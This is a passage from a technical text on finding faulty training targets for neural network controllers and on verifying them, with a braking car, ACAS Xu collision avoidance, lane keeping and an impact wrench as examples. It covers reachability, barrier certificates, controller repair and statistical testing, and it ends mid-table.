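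Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were less serious. The safe regions assume that the pilot follows an advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild one and strengthens it later. In a longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues also accepted an advisory if a later one could still guarantee safety. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. The earlier criterion still gave about 15 billion, even though the researchers applied it only to states with no previous advisory. Checking all the grid points for 16 combinations of assumptions took about eight days on ten 48-core computers.

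The safe regions are a more independent reference than a property written from intuition, because they follow from equations of motion instead of the table's rewards and probabilities. They are not fully independent, though, because Jeannin and colleagues took the pilot's assumed acceleration and reaction time from the ACAS X design. If real pilots respond more weakly than assumed, the table and the safe regions are wrong in the same way, as the braking car's targets and plant model were.

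Their comparison also covers only the grid points, so they call it a thorough test, not a verification. Between grid points, ACAS X interpolates the scores and picks the advisory with the highest one. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one grid point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 8 at both. C is never picked at either grid point, so checking only those points would never test it. Halfway between them, however, A and B both score 5, and C is picked with 8. Checking a training dataset likewise leaves the network's behavior between data points untested, and unlike ACAS X, the network doesn't follow a known interpolation rule.

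Both comparisons assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) extends the safe regions to intruders that manoeuvre. It treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently, and proves that the ownship has a winning strategy from certain states, whatever the intruder does within stated limits.

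### Running the target source in closed loop

An engineer can see the consequences of a target more simply by letting the source of the targets control the plant. If the braking car's labelling program controls a simulated car that decelerates at 5 m/s², the engineer sees the crash before any training. The crash would not appear in a simulator that assumes 8 m/s².

Closed-loop runs can also show that a target is acceptable even though it looks wrong in isolation. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of the counterexamples from their first criterion into test encounters for the full ACAS X system. The system resolved many of these encounters by issuing further advisories, and those results led them to develop the more lenient criterion. However, a run that ends well shows only that the system recovered in that encounter, whereas a safe region covers every permitted response by the pilot.

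Even if the target source is correct, the targets may be wrong, because a script can introduce a fault when it converts or saves them. The engineer can test for this by using the dataset itself as the controller. At each step, a program finds the recorded state nearest to the current one and applies its target. With the speed controller whose commands were recorded two seconds late, the speed error would alternate between 1 and −1 m/s, even though the original controller works perfectly. The test needs closely spaced examples, since otherwise the nearest recorded state may be too different from the current one. If the target source visits states with no close neighbours in the dataset, the dataset is probably missing those states.

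With a human target source, reruns are expensive and never quite the same. The engineer may have only the dataset to run.

### Recomputing the targets

If an optimiser produced the targets, a second solver can repeat the calculation. Suppose a speed controller chooses the acceleration u that minimises (e + u)² + u², where e is the current speed error. The best choice is u = −e/2, so for e = 4 m/s it is −2 m/s², which gives an objective value of 8. If the first solver ran out of time and returned its latest attempt of −0.5 m/s², the objective value of the recorded command is 12.5. Comparing this with the second solver's result exposes the failure, because the recorded value is 4.5 higher.

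Comparing costs instead of commands avoids false alarms when two different commands are equally good. The program must also check that each recorded command stays within the limits, since a command that breaks them can have a very low cost.

The second solver can't detect a mistake in the problem given to both solvers. If the intended cost was (e + u)² + 3u², the correct command for e = 4 is −1, but both solvers will return −2. Finding this fault requires a second model, built from the requirements and measurements without copying values from the first.

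The second model will also have errors. Suppose brake tests show that the car decelerates at between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s². At 20 m/s, with the 5-metre margin, the car should start braking somewhere between 43.5 and 46.7 metres from the obstacle. The engineer can't tell from the tests which target is correct between those distances. But a "hold" target at 40 metres is wrong for every deceleration in the measured range, so the engineer can reject it without knowing the exact deceleration.

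### Looking for contradictory neighbours

The last kind of check needs no outside reference. In most places, a small change in the state should change the correct command only slightly, so very different targets for neighbouring states are suspicious. For commands that vary continuously, a program can flag any pair for which

|uᵢ − uⱼ| > K·‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖

where K is the steepest change that the intended behaviour allows. With a speed controller that should command −0.5e, K is 0.5. Targets for speed errors of 1.0 and 1.2 m/s may then differ by at most 0.1 m/s². If they differ by 0.6, at least one of them is wrong.

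If the controller has only two commands, the program can compare each target with those of its ten nearest neighbours and flag it if at least eight disagree. Suppose 2% of the braking examples have had their targets swapped at random. Far from the boundary between "brake" and "hold", the program misses a wrong target only if three or more of its neighbours are also wrong, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. The program should remove exact duplicates first, because copies of a wrong example would count as neighbours that agree with it.

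This check misses consistent faults. The wrong deceleration moves the line between "brake" and "hold", but neighbouring targets on each side of the new line still agree. More faults can be harder to detect than fewer. Earlier, 106 wrong targets among 210 were enough to make a car crash at 29 m/s. Because they are evenly mixed with correct ones, about half of all neighbouring pairs in that region disagree, compared with about 4% when 2% of targets are swapped at random. If all 210 were wrong, the disagreements would disappear except at the region's edges.

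Some contradictions in the training targets are legitimate. Advisories in the ACAS Xu tables change abruptly where two scores cross, and a car's best steering command may jump from left to right. These pairs are still worth checking because a network may average their targets.

The table applies the checks to some of the faults described earlier. "Saving" means any step between the target source and the finished dataset.

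| Fault | Safety property | Target source in closed loop | Recomputing | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plant parameter | found if the property uses the right value | found if the simulator uses the right value | found only with a second model | missed |
| Failed optimiser output | found if it violates the property | found if a run reaches the state and goes wrong | found | found if neighbouring targets are sound |
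| Wrong unit when saving | found if it violates the property | missed | found | found if it makes commands change too steeply |
| Random swaps when saving | found inside the precondition | missed | found | mostly found |

### Requirements for label accuracy

A team that has run these checks still has to decide whether the targets are good enough. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) propose a method for this and illustrate it with a driverless regional train. One of the concerns it covers is "inaccurate data labels". Schnitzer and colleagues argue that AI introduces new sources of systematic failure, so it needs different methods from those in sector standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Their method is a research proposal, not a standard, and international and European committees were still working on standards for AI when they wrote.

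The team first selects the concerns that apply to its system and breaks each one down until it can be measured. It then writes requirements that the evidence must show to be either true or false. For labels, a requirement might specify quality controls during labelling. The team then measures, corrects and measures again until every requirement is met. Schnitzer and colleagues want label problems dealt with early, before they spread to later stages of development. They don't prescribe one threshold for every system, and they warn that a threshold for a single component can create false confidence. They ask safety, AI and domain experts to judge together whether the evidence is adequate.

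For the braking car, the requirement "at most 0.5% of the targets are wrong" doesn't say what the targets should be compared with. An auditor could compare 736 random targets with the labelling program's own formula, find no errors, and pass the faulty dataset, since the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate would be just below 0.5%. A better requirement is "no example within the stopping distance measured in a brake test has the target 'hold'". A program can check this on all 10,000 examples, and the faulty dataset fails with about 750 violations.

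## Proving closed-loop safety without relying on the targets

A closed-loop proof takes a trained network, a plant model, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, and shows that the plant cannot get from any starting state to an unsafe one while the network is in control. The proof does not use the training targets, so matching them does not count as evidence of safety. The braking car's network copies its targets almost perfectly, and at 20 m/s it starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle. If the plant model uses the measured deceleration of 5 m/s², the proof fails, because the car needs 40 metres to stop.

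A failed proof doesn't always mean that the controller is unsafe, and how much it reveals depends on the method.

### Forward reachability

Suppose the plant moves from state xₖ to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ), wₖ), where π(x) is the network's command and w is a disturbance such as wind. Forward reachability begins with the set of starting states and computes every state the plant could be in after one step, then two, and so on. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that computing these sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear plants with neural controllers. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one.

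*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes one way to compute a step. The verifier bounds each nonlinear function in the plant from above and below with flat pieces. It combines these bounds with the network in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving the program gives a box that contains every possible next state, and the next step starts from that box.

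Boxes can cause false alarms. Suppose the engineer has corrected the braking car's targets, so that the network starts braking v²/10 + 5 metres from the obstacle. For speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, braking then starts at distances from 15 to 45 metres. A box around these states also includes a car travelling at 20 m/s only 15 metres from the obstacle. That car would crash, but this state never occurs under the controller.

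Splitting the box removes the false alarm. Between 19 and 20 m/s, braking starts at 41.1 to 45 metres. The worst corner of this smaller box is 20 m/s at 41.1 metres, and the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the proof succeeds. With the original faulty targets, braking starts at 27.6 to 30 metres over the same speeds. Further splitting can't make that proof succeed, because all of these states lead to a crash.

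The number of boxes that splitting produces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Slices of 0.5 m/s are narrow enough for the corrected controller at all speeds up to 30 m/s, which makes 60 slices. Dividing each of five variables into 60 would produce about 778 million boxes.

Repeated steps add another error. Suppose each step rotates the plant's state by 45 degrees around the origin. A square set with sides of 1 becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of 1.41. The next step rotates that larger box. After eight steps the real set has returned to its original square with sides of 1, but the computed box has sides of 16. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, calls this the wrapping effect and reports that it made errors grow rapidly in early tools that analysed the network and the plant in turn.

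A verifier can avoid the intermediate boxes by using symbolic reachability, which treats several steps as a single calculation. In the rotation example, this would return the original square exactly. But the calculation has to include a copy of the network and the plant for every step, which makes it much harder to solve.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) limits the number of boxes by splitting a box only if the network could give more than one advisory within it. For a vertical collision-avoidance controller with four continuous inputs, this took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 for uniformly small boxes. In the worst case, computation time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

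They also criticise reachability for giving only a yes-or-no answer, which marks a system as unsafe even if the dangerous state is extremely unlikely. Their method instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near collision from each box, assuming the worst advisory the network could give anywhere in the box. If the network advises a climb in part of the box, with a 1% risk, and levelling off in the rest, with a 10% risk, the whole box gets a limit of at least 10%. This limit also depends on the probabilities in the plant model.

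Most forward proofs cover a fixed number of steps, but a proof can cover unlimited time if the sets of reachable states stop growing. If every state reachable at step k + 1 was already in the set for step k, no later step can add a new state. So if no run has reached an unsafe state by then, none ever will.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for unlimited time without following the plant step by step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. For a plant whose state changes at the rate x′ = f(x, π(x)), B must meet three conditions:

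B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 for every state where B(x) is close to zero

The left side of the last condition is the rate at which B changes as the plant moves. A run starts with B at or below zero, and B can't rise past zero, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. If the controller and plant update in discrete steps, the last condition becomes B(xₖ₊₁) ≤ 0 whenever B(xₖ) ≤ 0.

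For the braking car, a suitable function is B = v²/10 − d, the stopping distance minus the distance to the obstacle. The starting states are those where the car can still stop in time, so B is at most zero. A car that is still moving when it reaches the obstacle has a positive B. During braking, v²/10 and d both fall at rate v, so B stays constant. While the car holds its speed, only d falls, so B rises at rate v. The corrected controller is always braking by the time B reaches −5, and therefore meets all three conditions. The faulty controller is still holding the car's speed at 20 m/s when the obstacle is 40 metres away, where B is zero and rising at 20 metres per second.

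Finding B usually takes the most work. Researchers can train a second network to serve as B, but then they have to prove the conditions for both networks together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that researchers had not verified such certificates in continuous time for anything beyond simple linear controllers. If a candidate B fails, that is not evidence that the controller is unsafe, because another candidate may still work.

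### Reusing a proof about permitted commands

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use safety proofs that already exist for many control problems instead of searching for a new certificate. The proofs are written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for reasoning about systems that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. Engineers can use it to prove that a control envelope, a rule for which commands are permitted in each state, keeps the plant safe forever. The verifier then only has to show that the network's command is permitted in every state covered by that proof. This check is open-loop, but it gives a closed-loop guarantee because the earlier proof already covers the plant's dynamics.

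An envelope for the braking car could permit "brake" in every state and "hold" only if d > v²/10. The faulty network violates this envelope at v = 20 m/s and d = 40 metres.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory except clear-of-conflict. They took the envelope from the work of Jeannin and colleagues on safe regions and assumed that the intruder flies level. Two networks, for "do not climb" and "do not descend", passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed. Each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions, and finding them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one counterexample, the network reversed an earlier advisory to climb and told the aircraft to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

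Over-approximation also caused false alarms here. The method replaces curved boundaries in the safety condition with straight pieces, and the resulting counterexamples for the "do not climb" network did not violate the exact condition. The researchers could prove this network safe only by checking each counterexample region against the exact condition. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found genuine counterexamples for both networks that had passed.

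In another case study, a network trained to steer an airship in changing wind performed very well on average. However, an attempt to prove it safe showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### A backward search through the ACAS Xu networks

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and computes which states could have led to them one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. If the search reaches a starting state, it has found a possible unsafe run. If it runs out of earlier states first, the system is safe under the model. As with the forward method, sets that are too large can produce false alarms. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for networks that keep a memory of past inputs, in which the user can limit the complexity of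 each set's description. Raising the limit makes the sets smaller, and eventually exact, but requires more computation.

Bak and Tran used a backward search to test the 45 ACAS Xu networks as a complete collision-avoidance system. Their idealised plant model excludes sensor noise, slow pilot responses and intruder manoeuvres, so a collision can't be due to any of these.

Rounding the state before giving it to a network simplifies verification. All states in one small cell then produce the same advisory, so the verifier can run the network once per cell instead of analysing its internal calculations. In the first attempt, the cells measured 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading.

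The researchers then divided the unsafe states into sets. They placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and covered the circle of radius 500 feet around it with 4 squares. They split the ownship's speed into 11 ranges, the intruder's speed into 12 and the ownship's heading into 240. They also had to consider the five possible previous advisories, and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout or losing vertical separation. This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 sets of unsafe states.

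For each set, the search works backwards one second at a time:

1. It assumes that a particular advisory was in force during the last second. The aircraft's motion is then linear, so the search can compute exactly where they were one second earlier.
2. It runs the networks on every cell in this earlier set and keeps the cells in which a network really would have given that advisory. There are five possible networks, one for each advisory before that.
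3. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, the search has found an unsafe run. Otherwise it repeats the process from the remaining cells.

An unsafe run found in this way belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. They halve the cell sizes and search again if the aircraft stay apart in the replay. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

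Bak and Tran's method usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, an intruder approached at 1,113 feet per second while the ownship flew at 140. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft were 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest starting the advisories at a greater distance, which would probably require retraining, or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

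They found a second encounter more worrying. A fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the ownship was already clear of its path. But the network advised a right turn, which took the ownship back into the intruder's path and brought the two aircraft within 254 feet of each other. From the initial state in the published trace, flying straight would have left about 4,300 feet between them. Designers often judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce the total number of near collisions, which can hide the ones a system causes.

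Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so the researchers tried to prove safety for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Using cells half as large in position and speed, they succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The two aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, just inside the 500-foot limit.

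The proof for fast aircraft applies to the rounded system, so the guarantee holds in flight only if the operator also rounds the inputs there. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks. That is more than twice the width of the unsafe circle, so they could pass through the circle without the proof detecting a collision. Bak and Tran say they could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets to cover the motion between checks.

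For comparison, simulations under the same ideal assumptions used starting states chosen evenly from the whole operating range. There were 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each kind of vertical motion.

| | Same altitude throughout | Losing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe runs per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
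| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With changing vertical separation, this amounts to about seven unsafe runs in 150 million, so most batches would have contained none. The backward search also found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second, whereas the intruder flew at 928 or more in every unsafe simulation at constant altitude. These rates of unsafe runs don't predict the risk in real traffic, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the operating range.

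The backward search is fast partly because it avoids analysing the networks. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler horizontal system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran's search handled the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds in 60.6 seconds, or about two processor hours if all 128 virtual processors were busy. The method would be much less practical for a controller with many inputs, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

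The study doesn't show that the training targets caused any of these collisions. Bak and Tran never ran the lookup tables in the same encounters, so they can't tell whether the networks reproduced a bad advisory or departed from a good one. In the encounter with the slow intruder, they suspect the way the angle is encoded instead. The advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's direction crossed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

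### Tracing a counterexample to its cause

To find out whether a training target caused the counterexample, the verifier first replays it with the real network and the most accurate plant model available, which removes false alarms. The verifier then reruns the system from the same initial state, with the target source in control instead of the network.

If the target source also causes a collision, the network's copying errors can't fully explain the collision. The target source may be wrong, or no controller could have avoided the collision from that state. If the target source stays safe, the network must have acted differently from it at some point, but the recorded targets could still be wrong if a script changed them.

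The replay with the target source may quickly diverge from the original run, so the verifier also has to examine the states that the network visited. At each one, it compares the network's command with the recorded target for the nearest training state and with an independent reference. For the braking car, the reference could be a controller based on a recent brake test. The table shows how to interpret the commands at 20 m/s and 40 metres.

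| Network | Recorded target | Independent reference | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | brake | a target fault that the network learned |
| hold | brake | brake | a sound target that the network copied badly |
| hold | no similar state in the data | brake | missing examples, possibly after drift |
| brake | hold | brake | a target fault that the network did not learn |
| hold | hold | hold | a reference with the same fault, or a wrong plant model or property |

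The first pattern also occurs if the brakes have worn since training, so the verifier should look for a brake test from the time of training. If the target source still exists, the verifier should also query it for a command. If it returns "brake" where the data contains "hold", that suggests a fault in saving or converting the targets.

With more than two commands, all three columns can differ. For example, a network might steer straight ahead where the target is left and the reference is right. The target is then probably wrong, and the network has also failed to reproduce it. If several commands are acceptable, a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, so the verifier should compare the commands' consequences instead.

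The disagreement that causes a collision may occur long before it. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the network and the reference disagree when the car is 35 metres from the obstacle, the network is wrong, but the crash is already unavoidable. The verifier should find the last state from which the reference could have prevented the collision and concentrate on the steps before it.

A disagreement before that point may still not have caused the collision. To test this, the verifier can rerun the encounter with the reference's commands at the suspicious steps and the network's commands at all other steps. If the collision disappears, correcting those commands was enough to prevent it. To confirm a target fault, the engineer can then correct the targets in that region and retrain several networks, since a single retrained network might avoid the collision by chance.

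In the ACAS Xu encounter where the ownship turned back into danger, the network advised a right turn, but the geometry shows that flying straight would have been safe under the model's assumptions. This fills two of the three columns, leaving only the advisory in the table that the network was trained on. If that advisory was also a right turn, the table's scores need examination, but if it was clear-of-conflict, the network is at fault.

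### Lane keeping with a sound record of performance

A study of automated lane keeping shows why the comparison with the target source has to include the counterexample itself. Researchers verified three neural controllers against a model predictive controller, the kind of optimiser described earlier as a source of targets. The networks performed as well as the optimiser under normal conditions, but the verifier found counterexamples for all three within minutes.

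The method uses a controlled invariant set, which is a set of states from each of which some command keeps the car inside the set. The verifier checks whether the network ever chooses a command that would take the car out of the set. As with a control envelope, this reduces closed-loop safety to checks on the network's inputs and outputs.

A simple version of this set assumes that the road can curve without warning, but a lane-keeping system can detect a bend ahead and prepare for it. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) demonstrates the difference in a simulation with five steps of preview. Both runs began in the same state, outside the safe set calculated without preview. The car that used the preview stayed in its lane, while the car restricted by the set without preview left its lane at the second step. In the lane-keeping study, including the preview reduced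 false alarms because the verifier no longer had to allow for arbitrary, unexpected bends.

The three failures don't establish that the targets were faulty. A network that matches an optimiser on ordinary roads can still fail in rare states, either because the optimiser makes the same mistake there or because the mistake is the network's own. To tell which, the researchers would have to run the optimiser from the counterexamples and compare its output with an independent reference.

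### Repairing the controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, the engineer may want to change the controller without retraining it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for this called ReachECO. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and give one command in each cell.

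ReachECO first runs a forward reachability analysis. When a box of states could become unsafe in the next step, it looks for another command that would prevent this. If no command can, the mistake came earlier, so the procedure goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the plant safe for two steps. It keeps going back until it finds a solution or reaches the starting states. It also records regions where no permitted command can prevent a failure, so that it doesn't search them again.

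Repairs for different boxes may require different commands in the same cell. A solver therefore searches for one set of commands that satisfies all the requirements, preferably with small changes to the original controller. ReachECO changes only the affected cells and repeats the forward analysis. It then returns either a repaired controller that is safe under the plant model for the stated period or "unknown".

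Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers and proved that all of them would avoid a collision indefinitely. The proofs covered about 96% of the starting states in the chosen range from which braking could still prevent a crash. On a smaller version of the task, proof and repair took 163 seconds on average. This fell to 29 seconds when the procedure recorded regions where a crash was unavoidable, and to 3 seconds when the researchers supplied the exact set of such states.

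Their results for a simulated car show how hard it can be to interpret a failed proof. The original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but the forward analysis found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, and Kresse and colleagues say the repairs there may have corrected rare failures or merely removed false alarms.

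The researchers trained their controllers with rewards, so the study doesn't test whether ReachECO can repair the effects of target faults. In principle it could, since the repair doesn't depend on why a command is unsafe. But the repair changes only the controller, so any faults in the dataset would remain.

For the braking car, the smallest possible repair would replace "hold" with "brake" wherever holding would leave the car unable to stop in time. About 750 of the 10,000 training examples lie in that region and have wrong targets. About 375 more have targets that are wrong only because they ignore the 5-metre safety margin. The proof requires only that the car doesn't hit the obstacle, so the repair would leave the network's commands in those states unchanged. At 20 m/s, the repaired car would start braking at 40 metres and stop with no distance to spare.

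The faulty data can also undo the repair. The repaired network's outputs would differ from about 7.5% of the held-out targets from the same program, while the original's differed from almost none. A developer who relied on that measure would prefer the original. If someone later retrained the network on the same data or used the data for another car, the dangerous commands would return. The engineer therefore has to use the counterexamples to find the wrong targets and correct their source.

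### Faults that a successful proof can miss

A safety proof holds only for the plant model it uses. If the braking car's model has the wrong deceleration, 8 m/s², then the function v²/16 − d is a valid barrier certificate for the faulty controller.

The property may also hold despite the fault. Suppose the labelling program had assumed a deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 5. At 20 m/s, the car would start braking at 55 metres instead of 45. These targets are wrong, but they make the car stop earlier, so we could still prove that it never hits the obstacle. Detecting the fault would require another property, such as a limit on unnecessary braking.

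A target fault can also lie outside the states the proof covers. The successful proofs for two vertical collision-avoidance networks considered only intruders in level flight and left out clear-of-conflict advisories. A wrong target for a climbing intruder, or one that wrongly cancels an advisory, could not have affected the result.

Even within the proved set, the controller that runs on the plant may differ slightly from the one in the proof. Many proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but real hardware rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can only move towards a wall. It chooses a speed v once every T seconds and must not travel further than its distance p from the wall, so the proof permits any v with Tv ≤ p. If T is 1 second and the robot is 0.5 metres away, 0.5 m/s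 is safe, but if a rounding error makes the actual speed 0.51 m/s, the robot hits the wall.

Leaving a margin for the error isn't enough, because when the robot is touching the wall, even a tiny unintended movement forwards is a collision, and the robot can't reverse to compensate. Teuber and colleagues show that the robot becomes safe against small errors if it can reverse. They describe the general question as a game in which one player chooses the commands and the other chooses the worst errors within a stated limit.

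They found a similar weakness in the cruise-control envelope that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had used in 2024. It relied on the car braking with exactly its maximum force, so a slightly weaker response could cause a collision. They changed the envelope, proved it safe for acceleration errors of up to 1.0 in the model's units, and showed that the existing network satisfied it. Including these errors increased verification time from 2 to 9.3 minutes. A separate program then produced a version of the network for real hardware, with rounding errors within that limit.

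The verification program can make rounding errors of its own. Bak and Tran point out that these errors can cause some tools for analysing networks to wrongly report a proof. A second tool that uses exact arithmetic, or one that rounds every bound outwards, can check the result.

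## Statistical testing and the faults it misses

When a controller has too many inputs for a closed-loop proof, or the plant model is a simulator whose equations nobody can analyse, the usual alternative is a statistical check on random runs. This works for any network and gives an upper limit on the failure rate. But a run counts as a failure only if it fails the test's own pass criterion, which for networks that imitate an optimiser is often agreement with that optimiser.

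### Testing whether a network stays close to its optimiser

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, by Hertneck and colleagues, is the model for much of this work. Copying an optimiser closely is not enough by itself. As *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out, small errors do not generally guarantee that the plant stays stable and within its limits. Hertneck and colleagues therefore first choose an error bound η and tighten the optimiser's limits to allow for it. They train a network on the optimiser's commands and test it as follows:

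1. Draw p starting states independently from a distribution Ω over the states in which the optimiser has a solution.
2. From each one, simulate the plant with the network in control until it reaches a small region around the desired state, where a simple backup controller can keep it safe.
3. At every step, also compute the optimiser's command. The run passes if the two commands never differ by more than η.
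4. Calculate the fraction of runs that pass, μ̃.

Each run counts as one sample, because the states within a run depend on each other. If μ is the true pass rate, the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2pε²)

Setting the right side to δ gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)). The network passes validation if μ̃ − ε is at least a required rate, μ_crit. If it passes, then with confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction μ_crit of runs starting from Ω are stable and stay within the limits.

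In the example, a network controls the flow of coolant to a chemical reactor. It learned from 1.6 million commands from an optimiser, and the error bound was 0.0051. Of 34,980 test runs, 99.87% passed. At 99% confidence, the margin ε is 0.0087, so the lower limit on the true pass rate is 99.0%, exactly the required rate.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

This guarantee combines a theorem with a measurement. The theorem is that the optimiser keeps the plant safe despite command errors of up to η. The test runs measure how often the network stays within η of the optimiser, but don't test the theorem's assumptions.

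Those assumptions concern the optimiser and its model. The equation x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) must describe the plant, and the limits on states and commands must be correct. An error in the command must change the next state by only a bounded amount, and some feedback rule must be able to bring nearby trajectories together. The backup controller must work in its region. If f contains the wrong deceleration, the theorem doesn't apply to the real car, but the network can still pass every run. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* likewise makes an optimiser's guarantees conditional on adequate tuning and on limits that the solver must not break.

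Suppose a tester applies this kind of check to the braking car in 10,000 runs, each starting 100 metres from the obstacle at a random speed of up to 30 m/s. A run passes if the network starts braking within 0.1 metres of where the labelling program would. All 10,000 pass. If the tester instead counts collisions in a simulator with the true deceleration of 5 m/s², the roughly 6,150 runs that start above about 11.5 m/s fail. If the simulator uses 8 m/s², no run fails.

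Alsmeier and colleagues replace the random runs with a condition on the training data. Let ε_D be the network's largest error on the training examples, and let L_MPC and L_NN be the fastest rates at which the optimiser's and the network's commands can change with the state. At a distance r from the nearest training example, the network's error is at most

ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)·r

If ε_D is 0.02 and both rates are 2, for example, an error bound of 0.1 requires r ≤ 0.02. If there are four state variables, each between 0 and 1, and r is the largest difference in any one of them, covering the state space takes 25⁴ = 390,625 examples. Each state and its training example must also lie in the same region where the optimiser behaves smoothly, which dense coverage alone doesn't ensure. This method removes the sampling uncertainty but still depends on the optimiser being right.

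### An impact wrench and a robot arm

An impact wrench tightens bolts with rapid blows from a rotating hammer. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) used Hertneck's test on a network that sets such a wrench's motor torque 1,000 times a second. The optimiser that the network imitates needed 116 milliseconds per command on a desktop processor, while the network needed 0.24 milliseconds.

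A run passed if the network's outputs never differed from the optimiser's by more than 2% of the outputs' normal range. Of 35,000 runs, 97.99% passed. Subtracting the margin of 0.87 percentage points gives a lower limit of 97.12% at 99% confidence, just above the required 97%.

This result supports a weaker conclusion than the one for the reactor. Benazet and colleagues did not tighten the optimiser's limits to allow for a 2% error. The optimiser is also allowed to exceed its limits on the plant's state, with a penalty, so even perfect agreement with it would not guarantee that the hammer stays within its safe range. The test runs also used the same plant model as the optimiser, a set of physical equations with a correction learned from hardware data.

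On the real wrench, the angle between hammer and spindle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2. In simulation, both the network and the optimiser had kept it close to 0.2. The researchers think the likely cause is a slight mismatch between model and hardware. If so, more runs of the same test would not have revealed it. The hardware experiment also didn't test the safety limit very hard. Resistance was moderate, and even the older speed controller, which had repeatedly broken the limit in simulation, stayed within it.

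Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, had already improved the method by allowing for errors in the plant model. They split the total disturbance that the optimiser can tolerate into one allowance for the model and another for the network. For one version of their optimiser, they set the model allowance by comparing a real robot arm's motion with the model's predictions. The largest deviation was 0.06, and they designed for 0.1. Setting the braking car's model allowance from brake tests would have exposed the wrong deceleration.

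But the network met the stricter criterion at only about 90% of the sampled points, which Nubert and colleagues acknowledge is not enough to guarantee whole runs. If each step independently had a 90% chance of meeting it, only 0.5% of 50-step runs would meet it throughout. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher. The arm did not fail in the reported experiments, although its commands sometimes exceeded their limits.

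### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any measurement between 0 and 1, so it allows for the widest possible variation in results. When failures are rare, results vary much less, and an exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter upper limit on the failure rate. After n runs without a failure, this limit q solves (1 − q)ⁿ = δ, so q = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If a controller passes all 10,000 tests, the two-sided Hoeffding upper limit on its failure probability at 99% confidence is √(ln(200)/20,000) = 1.63%. The exact one-sided limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/10,000) = 0.046%, about 35 times lower. The table also shows both calculations for the published results.

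| Test | Runs | Failures | Hoeffding limit | Exact limit |
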